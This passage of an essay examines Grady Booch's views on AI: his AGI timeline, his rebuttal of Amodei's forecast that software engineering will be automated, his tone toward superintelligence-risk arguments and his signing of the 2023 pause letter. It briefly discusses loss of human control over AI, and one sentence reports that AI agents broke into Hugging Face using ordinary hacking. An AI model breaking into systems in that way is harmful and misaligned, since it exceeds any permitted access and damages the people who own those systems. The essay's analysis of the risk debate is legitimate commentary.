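This evidence weakens one of Booch's reasons for his forecast, the belief that the remaining software problems will take a long time to solve. It does not settle the forecast itself, which allows for AGI as late as the end of the century. Nor does it affect his argument about the worm or his account of past failed predictions, which is as accurate as it was in 2023. It also poses a problem for Marcus's claim that LLMs were a detour, since the systems in the table grew out of them. Booch does not appear to have publicly revised his timeline since the exchange.

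### Whether AI will take over software engineering

Booch has also disputed a forecast with a much shorter deadline. Dario Amodei made it in an interview with *The Economist* at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 20, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year*. In NE Herald's fuller quotation, Amodei said "I think… I don't know…" and then that "we might be six to twelve months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do end to end.

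Two weeks later, the host of The Pragmatic Engineer's podcast gave Booch a blunter version, that software engineering "will be automatable in 12 months", and presented it as a quotation. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers* prints almost the same words as a social media user's reaction to the interview. It also reports that Amodei admitted he wasn't sure how fast the change would come, so Booch was answering a more confident claim than Amodei had made. But his main objection applies to both versions, because "end to end" covers much more than writing code.

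The host had a reason to take Amodei seriously. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code, which many engineers doubted. By that October he was saying this was true at Anthropic and at several companies it worked with, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude*. But he also warned against concluding that engineers were becoming obsolete, and Booch makes a similar point.

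Booch rejected the new forecast in very rude terms. He said software engineers balance many forces, including the speed of light, the size of a team, the law and whether anyone should build the thing at all, and that code is only one of their tools. He divides the history of the field into three golden ages. Programmers thought mainly in algorithms until the late 1970s and in objects until about 2000, and since then they have increasingly assembled whole systems from existing libraries and platforms. He sees AI coding tools as a continuation of this third age.

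Booch says programmers feared for their jobs at each step. When the first compilers appeared, people who wrote machine-level code by hand insisted that no machine could match them. They were wrong, and their skill lost much of its value, but the demand for software grew anyway. Booch expects the same to happen again. "Your tools are changing, but your problems are not," he told developers. He thinks people who build simple apps or maintain software delivery infrastructure will lose some work, and he advises them to move up to designing systems.

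Booch's comparison with compilers has a weakness that no published critic seems to have raised with him. A compiler translates a program whose behavior someone has already decided, while an agent given a sentence of English has to make many of those decisions itself. In Booch's own example, he wanted an interactive diagram built with D3, a JavaScript library he had never used, so he told the AI code editor Cursor to make the simplest possible version with five nodes. Cursor made the first design as well as translating his request into code, and Booch then studied the result and asked for changes.

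Booch replies that this works only for things people have done "hundreds and hundreds of times before". He says the tools have learned common patterns, mostly from web applications, and that computing is much broader than that. The mathematical results are hard to reconcile with this, since nobody had solved those problems before. However, a proof can be checked step by step, and there is no similar check on whether a hospital should buy a particular system or whether its staff could use it.

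金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on Anthropic's securities filing, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. This supports Amodei's older forecast about who writes the code. It does not show who decided what to build or whether the result was good enough, so Booch can accept the figure without changing his position.

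Anthropic's other figures even support Booch's position. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, yet in August the company still estimated that its research had become less than twice as fast. If writing code had been most of the work, the two figures should have been closer.

OpenAI's task results are a better test of "end to end" because they count work that agents finished without human help. They are estimates for research tasks at one company, so they don't measure the whole profession. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a trained model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development". These agents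 were therefore not doing most of an engineer's job in October, and Amodei's 12 months end on January 20, 2027.

The trend gives Booch less support. OpenAI's estimate for the two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March and twice that in October, and for the four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%. Amodei's prediction for 2026 could still come true a few years late. Booch told developers that the fundamental skills "are never going to go away", which is surprising because he usually avoids ruling things out. He believes that a synthetic mind will exist someday, and such a mind could presumably weigh costs, laws and ethics as an engineer does. His reassurance can therefore hold only until AGI is achieved.

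## Whether Booch answers risk arguments or ridicules them, and what changed after 2022

Critics have faulted other AI skeptics for mocking arguments that superintelligence is dangerous, or questioning the motives of the people who make them, without showing which step of the argument is wrong. Booch is often funny about AI and sometimes rude, so the same charge could be made against him, but nobody appears to have made it in print.

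Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell made a mild version of this criticism in 2016, when they replied to Oren Etzioni that the risk can be real even if superintelligence is far off. In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, answered a talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski. He had judged the belief in dangerous superintelligence partly by the psychology of the people who hold it, and the institute objected that this is a poor way to tell whether it is true. Neither reply was about Booch.

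Motives matter in some cases, such as when a chief executive forecasts what AI will do within a year. He is mostly asking people to take his word for it, so it is fair to ask what he gains if they do. Bostrom's reasons for writing are irrelevant because he published his premises, and readers can check them without trusting him.

### Jokes, insults and reasons

| Booch's remark | Target | Reason given with it |
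|---|---|---|
| An AI like Skynet, the computer in *The Terminator*, "ain't gonna happen" (2016) | Bostrom's risk argument | Nobody is building AI with that much power. |
| "Don't tell Siri this", but people can always unplug the machines (2016) | Bostrom's risk argument | The joke is part of the reason. |
| "Any sufficiently advanced AI hype is indistinguishable from grift" (November 2025) | Probably sales claims, but he names nobody | None |
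| Amodei's forecast is "utter bullshit" (February 2026) | A forecast about engineers' work | Several, about what engineers do |
| "Doomerism" gets "a lot of press" (February 2026) | People who make alarming predictions about AI | None |

The first two remarks come from the TED talk, and 33rd Square's *Grady Booch Says We Should Not Fear Superintelligent AI* (2017) reprints both. Booch introduces Bostrom less fairly. He lists *The Matrix*, *Metropolis*, *The Terminator* and *Westworld* as stories about this kind of fear, then says Bostrom's book takes up the same theme. His audience could easily conclude that the argument came from the films. But he also calls Bostrom's supporters brilliant and goes on to give reasons. His main fault in the talk is getting Bostrom's argument wrong rather than ridiculing it.

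Booch was blunter about the talk's origins in February 2026, when he told Oxide and Friends that Bostrom's book had annoyed him, that he had thought "this sucks", and that he had wanted to tell Elon Musk and Bill Gates what he thought. His annoyance doesn't make his reasons any worse, and critics who want him to ignore Bostrom's motives can't consistently hold his own against him.

The post about grift plays on Arthur C. Clarke's line that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. A mirror of Booch's Bluesky account shows it with no link and no sign of what prompted it. "Hype" usually means overselling, so he was probably mocking sales claims. Some skeptics also count extinction warnings as hype, since a product that might end the world sounds impressive. Nothing in the post suggests that Booch meant those warnings, but if he did, he didn't answer them. Seven weeks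 earlier, he had posted more seriously that a system whose output must always be accurate needs a very different architecture from one whose output only has to be good enough. That reads like an argument behind the joke, although it doesn't mention AI.

Booch argued against Amodei's forecast as well as insulting it. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that he respected what Amodei was saying, brought up Amodei's business motive, and then called the forecast bullshit. He went on to give his reasons and admitted that AI would speed some things up. The whole reply takes about eight minutes, according to the timestamps on The Pragmatic Engineer's page. Amodei was forecasting what AI would do to a profession, so Booch would not have been dodging an argument about extinction even if he had offered only the insult.

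The charge best fits Booch's remarks about doomerism. He told the hosts of Oxide and Friends that doomerism brings publicity and that being level-headed "won't get you on Fox News". Both remarks are about why people make alarming predictions, and neither helps show whether the predictions are right. His first example was Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to the singularity, so Booch seems to use "doomerism" for almost any dramatic prediction about AI. Reassurance can attract attention too, as the popularity of his TED talk shows.

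He also said on the podcast that the singularity was good for selling books and had "no substance". He had made the same joke to Marcus in 2023, but that time he gave a reason, saying the term is too imprecise and loaded for people to discuss rationally.

### What Booch told Marcus

The exchange with Marcus is the best evidence against the charge that Booch ridicules arguments instead of answering them. Booch agreed at once to talk on the record, argued at length with someone who knew the subject, and volunteered that his work as a systems architect had biased him. He also joked, but usually to make a point, as when he added armor and laser beams to his example of the worm.

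Booch said he would be delighted if AGI came sooner than he expected, and promised Marcus an extra large pizza to share on the beach while they watched "the fall of civilization". He then became more serious, writing that humanity is "ill-prepared to properly metabolize such a superior intelligence". He asked what power and rights individuals would have in the shadow of the "metacorporation" that would undoubtedly build it, whether people would treat the new minds as slaves, and how those minds would further divide the rich from the poor.

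In the TED talk, Booch had called fears of AI "unfounded", meaning the fear that an unfeeling machine would subjugate people. In 2023 he was mainly afraid of what people and companies would do with a synthetic mind, or to it. He did not tell Marcus that such a mind might escape human control. A synthetic mind would frighten him only if it arrived suddenly, within a single generation, which he did not expect.

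Even so, Booch's 2023 remarks weaken two of the talk's reassurances. One was that AI would learn human values from its training. In the talk he called these "our values", as if it were clear whose they were. In 2023, Marcus told him it was terrifying that current AI depends so much on random details of its training data, and suggested that AI might be safer if people could instill values in it directly. Marcus did not mention the TED talk, but this seems to be the closest anyone has come to challenging Booch on that premise. Booch agreed that instilling values could make people safer, but asked "whose values?" He added that if he and Marcus were leaders in the Chinese government, they would be having a very different conversation.

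The other reassurance was that "we" can always unplug the machines. But if a giant corporation owns and profits from a machine, the people who want to unplug it may not be able to. Booch never drew this conclusion, but it follows fairly directly from his worry about how little power individuals would have.

Booch called the subject "another topic for another time", and Marcus set it aside too. Booch has argued carefully with a well-informed critic about when AGI will arrive, but he does not appear to have had a similar exchange about whether it would be dangerous.

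### The pause letter

Soon after the exchange, Booch signed a public warning about AI, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter, dated March 22, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a pause if the labs would not agree to one quickly. The news site Townhall listed Booch among the biggest names to sign, and reprinted a March 29 post in which Marcus, who had signed too, also named him as a signatory. Marcus knew Booch well enough that a mistake is unlikely.

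The letter is hard to reconcile with some of the views in the TED talk. It raises the possibility of nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and asks whether people should risk losing control of their civilization. It also warns of "profound risks to society and humanity", and its first footnote, on the research behind that warning, cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Booch had given the talk because that book annoyed him.

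But Booch could have signed the letter for other reasons. It also warns of propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs, and asks labs to make existing systems more accurate and trustworthy, which he thought LLMs were not. The signatories wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and Booch had just told Marcus much the same thing about technologists. He does not appear to have explained publicly why he signed.

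Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, found that a large majority of the signatories they heard from did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. The two MIT students sent 143 emails, mostly to early signatories, and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. Almost none of the signatories they heard from had much hope that the pause would happen. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he thought AI was too important to leave to the free market. Others worried mainly about misinformation, jobs or the concentration of power. One signatory, James Koppel, did worry most about extinction, and argued that even a 1% chance of it would be reason enough to stop.

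Some of their reasons would appeal to a software engineer. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called the release of systems that nobody understands "just bad engineering". Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge would not just build one and let the public try it.

The sample was small and included only people who chose to reply, so it can't establish what Booch thought. It does show that signing the letter is weak evidence of a belief in extinction risk, so Booch's signature alone doesn't mean he had changed his mind about superintelligence. Of his claims, the signature is hardest to reconcile with the one that worrying about superintelligence is "a dangerous distraction", because the letter draws attention to the loss of control even if someone signs it out of concern for jobs or accuracy.

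The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* would be a better test because, unlike the pause letter, it is about superintelligence itself. It asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. It is not clear whether Booch has signed or commented on it.

### Tone since 2025

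Booch did not become steadily more alarmed after 2023. Rock the JVM's August 2025 interview, *Grady Booch on Software Architecture, Effective Communication, and Computing*, has a chapter called "AI fear-mongering: then vs. now", followed by "Computing as a tool for subjugation". The host may have chosen the titles, but Booch combined similar ideas in his own words six months later.

On Oxide and Friends in February 2026, Booch said, "I'm not worried about the rise of superintelligence." He was worried about billionaires who want to use AI to increase their power. He was about as calm about the machines as he had been in the TED talk, and still had the concern about powerful people that he had expressed to Marcus.

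This time Booch gave a new reason for not worrying, which is that LLMs cannot form theories from data. He said an LLM trained on all the scientific literature up to the mid-1800s would never have discovered cells or viruses, because they were not in its training data. The hosts agreed, and nobody seems to have challenged him on it since.

The example is wrong about cells. Robert Hooke described them in 1665, and by 1839 biologists had proposed that all plants and animals are made of them, so the model would have read about them. Viruses are a better choice, since scientists first found evidence of them in the 1890s, but they did so by passing the sap of diseased tobacco plants through very fine filters and seeing that it could still infect healthy ones. A brilliant person who had read everything published by 1850 but had no laboratory would probably not have discovered viruses either, so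 the example may be better evidence of the need for experiments than of what an LLM can infer.

Booch's argument also applies only to LLMs, whereas Bostrom's concerns superintelligence of any design, and Booch himself expects that people will one day build a mind on some other architecture. An AI also doesn't have to invent a scientific theory to do damage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face five months later used ordinary hacking.

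He was most optimistic about engineers' work. He told listeners of Oxide and Friends to "take a deep breath", and in The Pragmatic Engineer's interview, released three days earlier, he told developers who feared for their careers that "this is the time to soar". Neither remark was about superintelligence. But on Oxide and Friends he also compared software's power to that of nuclear weapons, because both change the balance of power, and urged developers to apply their own ethics when deciding whom to work for.

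Booch talks as if people must choose between fearing billionaires and fearing superintelligence, but each danger could make the other worse. Someone racing rivals for power has less reason to slow down and check that a system is safe. Booch signed a letter in 2023 that made this complaint, describing AI labs in "an out-of-control race" to build minds that not even their creators could reliably control.
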